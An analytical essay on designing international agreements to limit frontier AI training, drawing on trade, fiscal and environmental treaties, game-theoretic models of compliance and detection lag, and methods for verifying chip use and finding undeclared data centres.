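Trade agreements offer one way to combine a fixed limit with judgement. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must prove special circumstances to exceed it. A high cap avoids many costly investigations but lets governments do more harm to each other. A training regime could likewise leave small runs unrestricted and require a safety case for large ones. A low cap would better protect other countries, but regulators would then have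 to judge many safety cases.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 operations permits a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 at the start. If the halving takes six months, the figure is 64 × 10^26. To keep the permitted ability constant, the regime would have to lower the cap at the same rate, so members who disagree about the rate of progress will also disagree about how fast to lower the cap.

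*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why a fixed threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. More ordinary models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, while better algorithms make models below it as capable as those its drafters were worried about. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

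The United States repeatedly had to raise its fixed limit on supercomputer exports. In 1991 it restricted exports of machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As foreign manufacturers caught up, it raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and, in several further steps, to 85,000 million in 2000, over 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines did little to restrict access to computing power. The government still kept using that measure until 2006.

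A single government can close a gap in its rules faster than the members of a treaty can, because the member that benefits from a gap in a treaty has to agree to close it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two chips to comply and sold them there. A year later, the Commerce Department banned the modified chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect, but sellers had already had a year to use the gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union planned missiles that would come down before completing an orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered these missiles until 1979.

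The EU's AI Act tries to avoid this by letting an official body change the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that count in law. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Commission must amend the threshold and add other indicators when changes such as better algorithms make this necessary. The result is a hybrid in which the threshold settles most cases with little effort, and officials judge the rest and keep the threshold up to date.

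How well this works depends on whether the Commission uses its power. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated and wrote that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Since the Act does not cap training, delay mainly causes extra paperwork. Under a treaty with a hard cap, developers waiting to train would put far more pressure on the official who could raise it.

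### Triggers based on results

A capability trigger depends on results, so better algorithms do not weaken it. Halac and Yared study when a rule based on results is better than a limit on actions. In their example, a rule for a central bank can either prescribe the interest rate or set an inflation target. The bank controls the interest rate but can only partly predict the inflation that follows. For AI, the action is the amount of computing power used, and the result is the model's capabilities.

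They find that a rule based on results is better only if the decision-maker can predict those results precisely enough. A developer that knew exactly what a run would produce could stay just below the trigger, and nobody would ever have to pause. Without that knowledge, it would sometimes cross the trigger by accident, and the resulting pause would leave everyone worse off. Rules based on results also become less attractive when the decision-maker is more biased and when the available penalties are mild.

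For now, the model seems to favour a compute limit, because new abilities can still surprise developers, competition gives developers a strong bias, and states have few penalties they would readily use against a great power. But the model assumes a stable relation between the action and the result, which algorithmic progress keeps changing. Halac and Yared find that the best rule combines the two, with a limit on the action that loosens when the result meets a target. A regime could similarly allow more computing to a developer whose latest models passed independent tests. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone in the model can observe the result, whereas a developer may be able to influence a test. A penalty would also come too late if a training run caused a catastrophe.

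*Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 proposal for capability triggers, shows that a seemingly fixed rule can still leave much to judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as failing a test, which other models are similar enough to pause as well, and when it is safe to resume. The paper leaves the thresholds for the first two decisions to later research. It suggests that the standard for resuming might be higher than the original standard for continuing, and that whoever applies it will probably need discretion.

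It offers four ways to assign these decisions:

| Version | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Each developer |
| A contract between developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for several developers | The auditor |
| A legal duty to pause | A regulator |

The paper favours the shared auditor as a practical compromise. A developer that runs its own tests can design them, deliberately or not, so that its models stay below the trigger. An outside auditor is less likely to do this. But developers may refuse to give one organisation so much power if its decisions are subjective, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

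The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development after detecting "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. This consensus is weaker than it appears, because experts who agreed with the statement could still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

### Who decides, and how they read the evidence

Members with different beliefs can see the same test result and reach different decisions in good faith. Suppose dangerous models fail a certain test 80 percent of the time and safe models fail it 20 percent of the time. Before the test, one member thinks a new model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. If the model fails, the first member should raise its estimate to about 8 percent and the second to 50 percent. If both would stop at 10 percent, the first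 continues and the second demands a halt. A third member that shared the first member's estimate but would stop at 5 percent would also demand a halt.

A rule requiring a pause after any failure would remove the need to decide each case separately. Members would still have to argue about the rule, but they could do so before knowing whose model would fail. This would make agreement easier, though not as easy as if they had no idea whose model would fail first, because the leading developers can expect it to be one of theirs.

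If the members choose discretion instead, they have to decide who holds it. In the example with A, B and C, if C came to accept B's lower risk estimates, the majority would move from the small limit to the medium one without amending the agreement. A might never have joined a regime with that limit. If a halt needs unanimous support, the most risk-tolerant member can always block it. Letting any member order a halt would protect A, but it would also let a member that had fallen behind use a halt to catch up. *Coordinated Pausing* raises the same worry about developers.

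A permanent expert body avoids some of this bargaining, but members will then compete over its appointments. Each will prefer experts whose prior estimates of risk are close to its own, and can truthfully call them well qualified. The dispute over risk tolerance then becomes a dispute over whom to appoint, which outsiders may find harder to follow than a dispute over a number.

### The Stability and Growth Pact

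European governments with different preferences about borrowing have tried to share numerical rules since 1997, when they adopted the Stability and Growth Pact. The pact enforces two limits from the EU treaties. A government's annual deficit should not exceed 3 percent of GDP, and its debt should not exceed 60 percent of GDP unless it is falling towards that level fast enough. Germany had pressed for a strict pact because it feared that governments more relaxed about borrowing would weaken the euro.

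The limits were fixed, but enforcement was discretionary. The European Commission could recommend the steps leading to a fine, and the member states' finance ministers then voted on them. By 2003 France and Germany were both over the 3 percent deficit limit, and the Commission recommended moving them to the last stage before sanctions. On 25 November the ministers instead put both procedures on hold and accepted promises to reduce the deficits. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. Portugal, a much smaller country, had already tightened its budget under the same procedure.

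The Commission challenged the ministers' decision to put the procedures on hold, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in July 2004. But the court could not make the ministers adopt the recommendations. Even with a binding treaty and a working court, enforcement therefore depended on a vote by governments that might later want the same leniency. The government that had asked for strictness was also among the first to need an exception, so a member's attitude at signing is a poor guide to how it will respond when the rule is applied to it.

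In 2005 the governments relaxed the rules by allowing more time to correct a deficit and giving more weight to "other relevant factors", which were largely a matter of judgement. They also relied more on the structural balance, an estimate of what the deficit would be without booms and recessions. Nobody can observe the structural balance directly, and economists often revise their estimates of it years later. These changes made the rule more accurate in principle but harder to check, as would happen if a training regime moved from counting operations to assessing danger.

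After the debt crisis, a 2011 reform shifted power to the Commission by making its proposed fines take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. This resembled Rogoff's solution, but the Commission was not always stricter than the governments. In 2016 it recommended setting the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero, and the governments agreed. The same year, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France". Up to 2024, the EU had fined Spain and Austria for misreporting statistics but had never fined a government for its deficit, which suggests that governments find it easier to punish false information than excessive borrowing.

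The latest major reform, in 2024, kept the 3 and 60 percent limits but based enforcement mainly on a four- to seven-year spending path that each government negotiates with the Commission. A government largely controls its spending, while its deficit depends partly on economic growth. In Halac and Yared's terms, the EU moved from a rule about results towards a rule about actions.

Data from the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, show that governments followed the EU's fiscal rules a little over half the time between 1998 and 2019, with large differences between countries. But a rule that governments often break can still affect what they do. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that the 3 percent limit drew deficits towards it, making both very large deficits and large surpluses rarer. A compute cap might similarly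 restrain the most reckless developers while encouraging cautious ones to train up to the limit.

Governments also manipulated their budget figures. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that the pact had led governments to hide deficits through creative accounting. In 2013 Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that governments over the 3 percent limit systematically forecast rapid improvements that did not happen. This bias was smaller in eurozone countries where an independent body produced the forecasts. These findings support having independent bodies test capabilities and estimate risks, rather than the developers and governments that the results would constrain.

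The pact is only a partial guide to AI. A large deficit mainly burdens the country that runs it, and lenders can charge that country higher interest. A dangerous training run may benefit one country while exposing all the others to the risk. Breaches of the pact also did not start a race, because one government's deficit does not make it dangerous for another to balance its budget. If a rival breaks a training limit, however, even a cautious member may feel it has to follow.

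A government can correct this year's deficit over the next few years, and the euro survived even though its members kept the rules only about half the time. But a training regime may not survive one serious breach if that breach causes a catastrophe or gives someone a permanent lead. A deficit limit of 3% of GDP also grows with the economy and has meant roughly the same thing since 1997, whereas a limit set at a fixed number of operations can become outdated within a few years.

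The comparison may be too optimistic for AI in one respect. France and Germany were bound by a court, a common currency and decades of shared institutions, and still avoided the penalty. The United States and China have much less to hold them to a rule, and a training regime that lacked either country would leave much of frontier AI outside its limits.

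## Terms that cautious and risk-tolerant members will both accept

A training regime needs both the United States and China as members, and it needs a limit strict enough to reduce the danger. These aims conflict when an essential member accepts more risk than the others, because a stricter limit gives that member more reason to stay out.

In the earlier example, states A and C want to allow only small training runs, while B would also allow medium ones, which A and B both think carry a 1 percent risk. If the treaty permits medium runs, B signs it and trains what it would have trained anyway. If the treaty permits only small runs, B stays out and carries out a medium run alone. In both cases, every member complies and the risk is 1 percent.

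A treaty's benefit depends on what its members would have done without it. The looser treaty achieves more if competition would otherwise push B into a large run, which carries a 5 percent risk. Capping runs at medium would then remove four-fifths of that risk, although A would still find the cap too lax.

### Few members or modest terms

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), asked how many states would join a treaty that nobody could force them to keep. In a simple version of his model, ten identical states decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit that any state cuts is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2. A state acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members do what is best for them as a group, so with k members, each cuts k units.

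| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A state that leaves saves most of its costs and still benefits from the others' cuts. If four of the ten states joined, one would leave, so the treaty can hold only three, although all ten would be much better off if everyone joined. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members when cooperation adds little to what states would do alone, but only a few when it would add a lot.

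A treaty that asks for less can leave its members better off. If members make only a third of the cuts that would be best for the group, all ten stay, and each gets about 28. That is well below 50 but more than twice what members of the strict treaty get. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus studied this effect in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008).

The argument for modest limits that more members will accept applies only partly to AI. Pollution adds up, so modest cuts by ten members can reduce it more than deep cuts by three. The danger from AI may depend mainly on the single riskiest training run, in which case a modest limit is little use if it permits that run.

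Modest treaties can also look more successful than they are. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply so often because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Many scholars in the 1990s had concluded that penalties mattered little, because states kept most of their treaties without much enforcement. The three call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties give members more to gain by cheating, and so need stronger penalties.

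By this reasoning, perfect compliance with the undemanding White House Accord would prove little, while the EU's often-broken fiscal rules may have changed more.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol began as a compromise and became both strict and universal. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1987 negotiations, the United States wanted cuts of up to 95 percent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. They agreed to halve consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Every UN member state has since joined.

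The protocol combined several ways of attracting members:

- Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten more years to comply.
- From 1990 rich members paid the extra costs of poorer ones. China and India, which had refused to sign in 1987, joined soon afterwards.
- Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out.
- The protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.
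- A two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits for everyone.

Circumstances greatly helped the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. By the agency's figures, the country would have gained even by acting alone. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some expected to profit from the substitutes. A country that cheated would gain cheap refrigerants but no military advantage.

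Scientific agreement was less of a precondition, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where risk estimates may stay far apart, but governments will find it harder to act on uncertain evidence when restraint means giving up more.

### What the same inducements would cost in AI

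Giving developing countries more time to phase out CFCs did limited harm to the ozone layer because they used few of them. But a looser training limit for the most risk-tolerant power would leave most of the danger in place. Members' duties would have to differ in some other way, such as who pays for inspections or how inspectors work. Even then, rivals compare their burdens. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

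Payments can help if the cautious members gain more from a strict limit than the risk-tolerant member loses. Suppose that under the small cap B loses 3, while A and C each gain 2. If A and C together pay B 3.5, all three gain. But a state that expects such a payment has a reason to exaggerate how much risk it would accept. Proposals for AI also rely on promises to share future wealth, which are no easier to believe than a leader's promise not to use its advantage.

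Reserving advanced chips for members pressures states that cannot make their own to join, but only if nonmembers cannot buy them. In December 2025 President Trump announced a deal allowing approved Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) described these chips as nearly six times as powerful as the version that complied with earlier export rules. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* had warned about a similar arrangement in August 2025, arguing that "pay-to-export" deals dilute American leverage. A country that can buy good chips has less reason to accept a training limit to get them. FDD also noted reports that Beijing would restrict purchases of some approved chips, so China may care more about independence from American suppliers than about access to their chips.

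A treaty can also be written to take effect only once the key parties have joined. If the treaty in Barrett's example collapsed unless all ten states belonged, a state that left would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it would stay. The threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe in that example, because the nine remaining states would get 41.5 each by keeping it. It is easier to believe between the United States and China, since neither is likely to hold back while the other races. However, such a clause gives a veto to every state whose membership is required. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it is still not in force.

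Finally, an agreement can start narrow and deepen over time. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend starting with the states that most want cooperation and admitting others later, so that reluctant states do not weaken the original terms. This approach suits AI poorly, because the governments that most want limits do little frontier training. The two governments that matter most would have to join from the start, so the early agreement would have to be narrow in content rather than in membership.

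*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches a step-by-step path to an agreement between the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Next, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

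The existing talks and the planned incident channel fit the early part of this path. The risk is that governments will stop there, because the early steps are the kind of shallow commitment that Downs and his colleagues described. Delay also makes the later steps harder. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread to more places and that governments may build large secret facilities.

### How three proposals choose their members

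Proposals for AI differ in whom they would bring in first and in how much they would ask.

| Proposal | Who starts | What members accept | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and allied chip-making countries | Certified national rules for frontier AI | Advanced chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | Chips, under monitoring, and continued use of existing AI |
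| Plan A | The United States and China | A shared ceiling on AI abilities, which rises over time | Access to AI; for later members, also data centres and a share of the wealth |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models the Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify that a country regulates frontier AI properly, and only certified countries could import large numbers of advanced chips. Few exporters would need to take part, because the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling chips would not help a country outside the agreement for long, because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

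Belfield concedes that his plan would encourage smuggling, could seem unfair to large importers such as the United Arab Emirates, and might antagonise China. He expects the agency to start without China, though the agreement would offer it a way to regain access to chips. That makes the plan easier to start but leaves out the country whose restraint the United States most wants. In 2024 he thought China was years if not decades from making advanced chips without foreign suppliers, but the sooner it can do so, the less it would gain from the offer.

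MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could admit others. Each of the two could veto any change to the rules, and other treaty members could only recommend amendments. The veto protects the more cautious of the two, because the other cannot loosen the limit alone. But either could also block a tighter limit, although the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency.

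The terms are strict. The 10^24 limit is below the amount of computing that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and the halt might last decades. Owners would have to accept monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft does allow for differences between members. Sites that matter for national security could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. The draft would also exempt safe uses such as medical technology.

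Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt did not exist in 2025. They think it would exist if leaders understood the danger, since "even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough". This treats the obstacle as a difference in risk estimates. But in Aarne and Petrie's example, a state that accepted the same 10 percent estimate would still defect if it was confident enough of winning, so persuading a risk-tolerant government of the odds might not be enough. Scher and colleagues' better argument is that a halt would also address mass unemployment and the concentration of power, so members could sign for different reasons.

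The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, explains that the two countries would raise the ceiling on AI abilities together, then pause for about ten years once AI was roughly as capable as the best human experts. Risk-tolerant members can accept a rising ceiling more easily than a long halt, because it gives them most of the benefits they want. Cautious members have to trust that AI roughly as capable as the best human experts would be controllable.

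The essay predicts that China will agree because it shares some of America's worries and would gain from an enforced tie, since it is behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that America is least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment.

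This is the most serious objection to Plan A, but its strength depends on the size of the US lead. A participant in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* says that whoever is falling behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, and that the United States would want one more if China caught up. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the gap has already narrowed substantially. As it narrows, an equal deal becomes more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing. The best time to negotiate may be when neither side knows who will be ahead in a few years.

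The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement. The United States would lower its risk ceiling if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. Neither country would have to sign anything, but the more risk-tolerant one would largely determine how strict both could be.

### States that stay outside

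How much outsiders matter depends on how long the regime has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *Introducing Plan A* gives outsiders less weight, calling the inclusion of other countries "a nice gesture" because few of them can do much with AI.

That may be right for a short pause, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 after five years, which many more countries could afford. Scher and colleagues would prohibit much AI research to slow this trend. A long agreement therefore has to place more restrictions on all its members or admit more countries.

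Most states without frontier models or the chips to train them have good reasons to join. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes their choice as one between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can withhold its best models or impose bad terms, and if they do not, they fall behind. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that middle powers care more about access to frontier AI than about strict rules. Guaranteed access might therefore be enough for them to accept a limit they have no immediate plans to exceed.

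Other countries may still resent a regime run by the United States and China. Plan A would give them little more than observer status. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one way to give some of them more influence. The United States and China would build new data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia and Canada. If the deal broke down, a rival could destroy the data centres there without starting a major war. The host countries would gain an important role but also become targets.

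MIRI's draft is much harsher towards states that refuse to join. Members would deny them AI chips by default and could, as a last resort, attack facilities they believed were developing superintelligence. A risk-tolerant state might join to avoid these measures, or it might conclude that it needed to develop strong AI quickly to protect itself.

A group with control over much of the chip supply already exists. AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* reports that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were the first partners in the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies and reduce dependence on China. Its members could one day make chip sales conditional on safety rules, as Belfield suggests, but China would have reason to see those rules as another part of a policy directed against it.

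### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even willing members need some idea of how much restraint is enough. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg studied this in an experiment with groups of ten people, reported in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

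Groups that knew the contribution threshold for avoiding catastrophe mostly reached it. Knowing only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 made little difference. When groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became almost inevitable. Players pledged less than they proposed, and gave even less.

This happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the last player's 15 chips cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Including the 5-cent payment, that is worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the giver, who pays €1 for an expensive chip.

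In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changes sharply once uncertainty about the threshold is small enough. With the payoffs above, knowing that the threshold was between 145 and 155 would be enough, because an extra chip in that range would be worth €1.55 to the giver. If the range were 140 to 160, the chip would be worth only €0.80, and players would again be tempted to hold back.

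Knowledge about AI is nowhere near that precise. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and governments may have very different ranges in mind. A government that thinks the danger is far off will see little value in restraining itself today. The experiments suggest that such governments could sincerely endorse a common goal and still do too little to reach it. They also suggest that a clear warning sign could change a great deal, while slightly better forecasts might not change much.

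A treaty could partly make up for this by setting its own threshold. If each member knew that the others would start racing as soon as anyone trained above 10^24 FLOP, crossing that line would have a predictable consequence, wherever the real danger began. The threshold would work only if members detected a breach and responded to it.

Cooperation on AI could be harder than in the game, because a state might hope to gain from crossing the threshold first, which no player could do. But two governments that talk regularly may find it easier to coordinate than ten strangers.

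### Whether Washington and Beijing can accept enforceable terms

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own AI companies, which include many of the largest, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The institute also warns that UN negotiations, which need consensus, tend to produce terms weak enough for the least willing member to accept. It expects serious rules only after a crisis, if at all.

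American law cannot slow Chinese developers, and Trump's stated reason for not slowing down is that China would catch up. Only an agreement binding on China could remove that reason. AI Frontiers adds that Trump's preference for bilateral deals may create openings for cooperation on shared risks. The talks since September are consistent with this but have not yet produced an enforceable term.

China's objection is harder to answer because it depends on what inspectors need to see. MIRI's draft would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which is close to what Chatham House says Beijing cannot accept. A limit on computing alone could require less disclosure. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run,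 and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Beijing may therefore find some enforceable terms acceptable even if the strictest are not. But when inspectors see less, the limit has to rely more on counting operations instead of assessing danger.

Chatham House may still be right that governments will wait for a crisis, and Scher and colleagues want a draft ready for that moment. But they also want training to stop before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe, and a crisis severe enough to change both governments' minds might come from such a model. The July attack on Hugging Face was not enough to produce a limit on training.

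## Detecting a breach soon enough

A training limit can fail even if other parties eventually discover every breach, because compliance also depends on the *detection lag*, the time between a breach and its discovery. In the yearly prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party that broke the agreement gained 1 in the first year and lost 2 in each later year, because its rival noticed and started racing too. Suppose the rival is just as certain to notice but takes three years. A party that values each year at six-tenths of the year before would gain 1.96 over those three years and lose only 1.08 afterward, so it would defect. With a one-year lag, the same party would gain 1 and lose 3, so it would comply.

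### The longest delay that pacing survives

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calculates how long this lag can be. In its model, two firms develop AI while safety measures advance at a fixed speed g, and a firm that races advances at speed 1. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Whenever the stronger firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits has a hazard rate of λ. Firms discount later profits at rate r, and each sees its rival's progress only after a lag L.

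If the hazard is constant, their Proposition 4 gives three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag is.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, pacing can hold only if the lag is at most a critical value, L*.
- At (1 − g)α or above, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing would not pay even if the rival never found out.

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in all three cases, so fast detection makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

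At L*, a firm gains exactly as much by racing in secret as by pacing. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Writing k for r − α + βg + λ, racing in secret is worth

(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r − α + β + λ).

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once the rival has noticed and started racing. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4, and the middle case covers hazards from 0.5 up to 1.

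| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag, L* | How much a lead built over that time adds to later profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |

The last column compares the cheat's profits after detection with what it would earn if both firms had raced from the start. The unit of time is arbitrary, and these discount rates and hazards would be implausibly high if it were a year, so the lags cannot be converted into months. Comparing the rows is more useful. Lowering the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, shortens the tolerable lag by about six-sevenths.

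Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same hazard, but each firm's temptation to cheat depends on its own estimate of the hazard. Suppose one member estimates the hazard at 0.9 and another at 0.6. If detecting a breach takes 0.3 units of time, the first complies and the second cheats. Monitoring therefore has to be fast enough to deter the member with the lowest estimate.

Risk tolerance has much the same effect as a low estimate of the hazard. A member that agrees the hazard is 0.9 but expects a disaster to destroy only two-thirds of its future profits might behave roughly as if the hazard were 0.6. If any member puts the hazard below 0.5, no inspection is fast enough. Cautious members will probably ask for the strictest inspections, but the regime needs those inspections mainly to restrain the most risk-tolerant member. If all members face the same inspections, the cautious ones will accept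 more intrusion than their own behaviour requires.

The model probably overstates the tolerable lag because it assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer releases it. A laboratory can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would build its lead faster. Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If outsiders learned about models only when they were released, withholding them would lengthen the lag and make pacing harder to sustain.

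### What inspectors can check

The delay between a breach and its detection depends partly on how often sites are checked. If inspectors visit every six months, they would find a breach that began at a random time three months late on average, but a careful cheat would start the day after a visit and go undetected for almost six months. Permanent cameras and sensors can report a breach much sooner.

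Chips are the best place to start. Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can work together on one training run. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Later, servers in known places could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This would require less access than inspections and would only need to reveal the chip's general location, but anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make it appear to be somewhere else.

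A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to check what they are computing. The owner of a declared data centre could log its chips' work, and the verifier could repeat a random sample to see whether the results match. If the verifier repeats one logged segment in twenty, the chance of catching at least one falsified segment is 95 percent when the owner has falsified 60, but 64 percent when the owner has falsified only 20. The owner also has to show that any unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. But repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and Scher and Thiergart expect that to be difficult.

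They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but send very little to other groups. That would be enough to answer users' questions, but a large training run needs far more traffic between groups. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment but would not need to see any code.

Work inside a laboratory is harder to verify. If a regime uses capability triggers, inspectors must know that they are testing the model the developer is using. Secure hardware could confirm this, but existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and the capability tests themselves are still immature. Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal almost any breach, including one that leaves no trace in the hardware. But nobody can predict when an employee will speak up, so a regime that relies on whistleblowers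 cannot guarantee that breaches will be detected quickly.

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before anyone could use them. They thought one version of the tamper-resistant devices Aarne and Petrie proposed could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Until such tools exist, inspectors can often rely on physical access instead, so a regime that began soon would need more intrusive inspections than one that began after the research was done.

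### Sites that nobody declares

All of this covers chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. For each, it looks for the *enforcement breaking point*, the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

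The first two tasks still work fairly well as the threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and only a handful of companies can make new ones. But finding hidden chips becomes much harder, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. One automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

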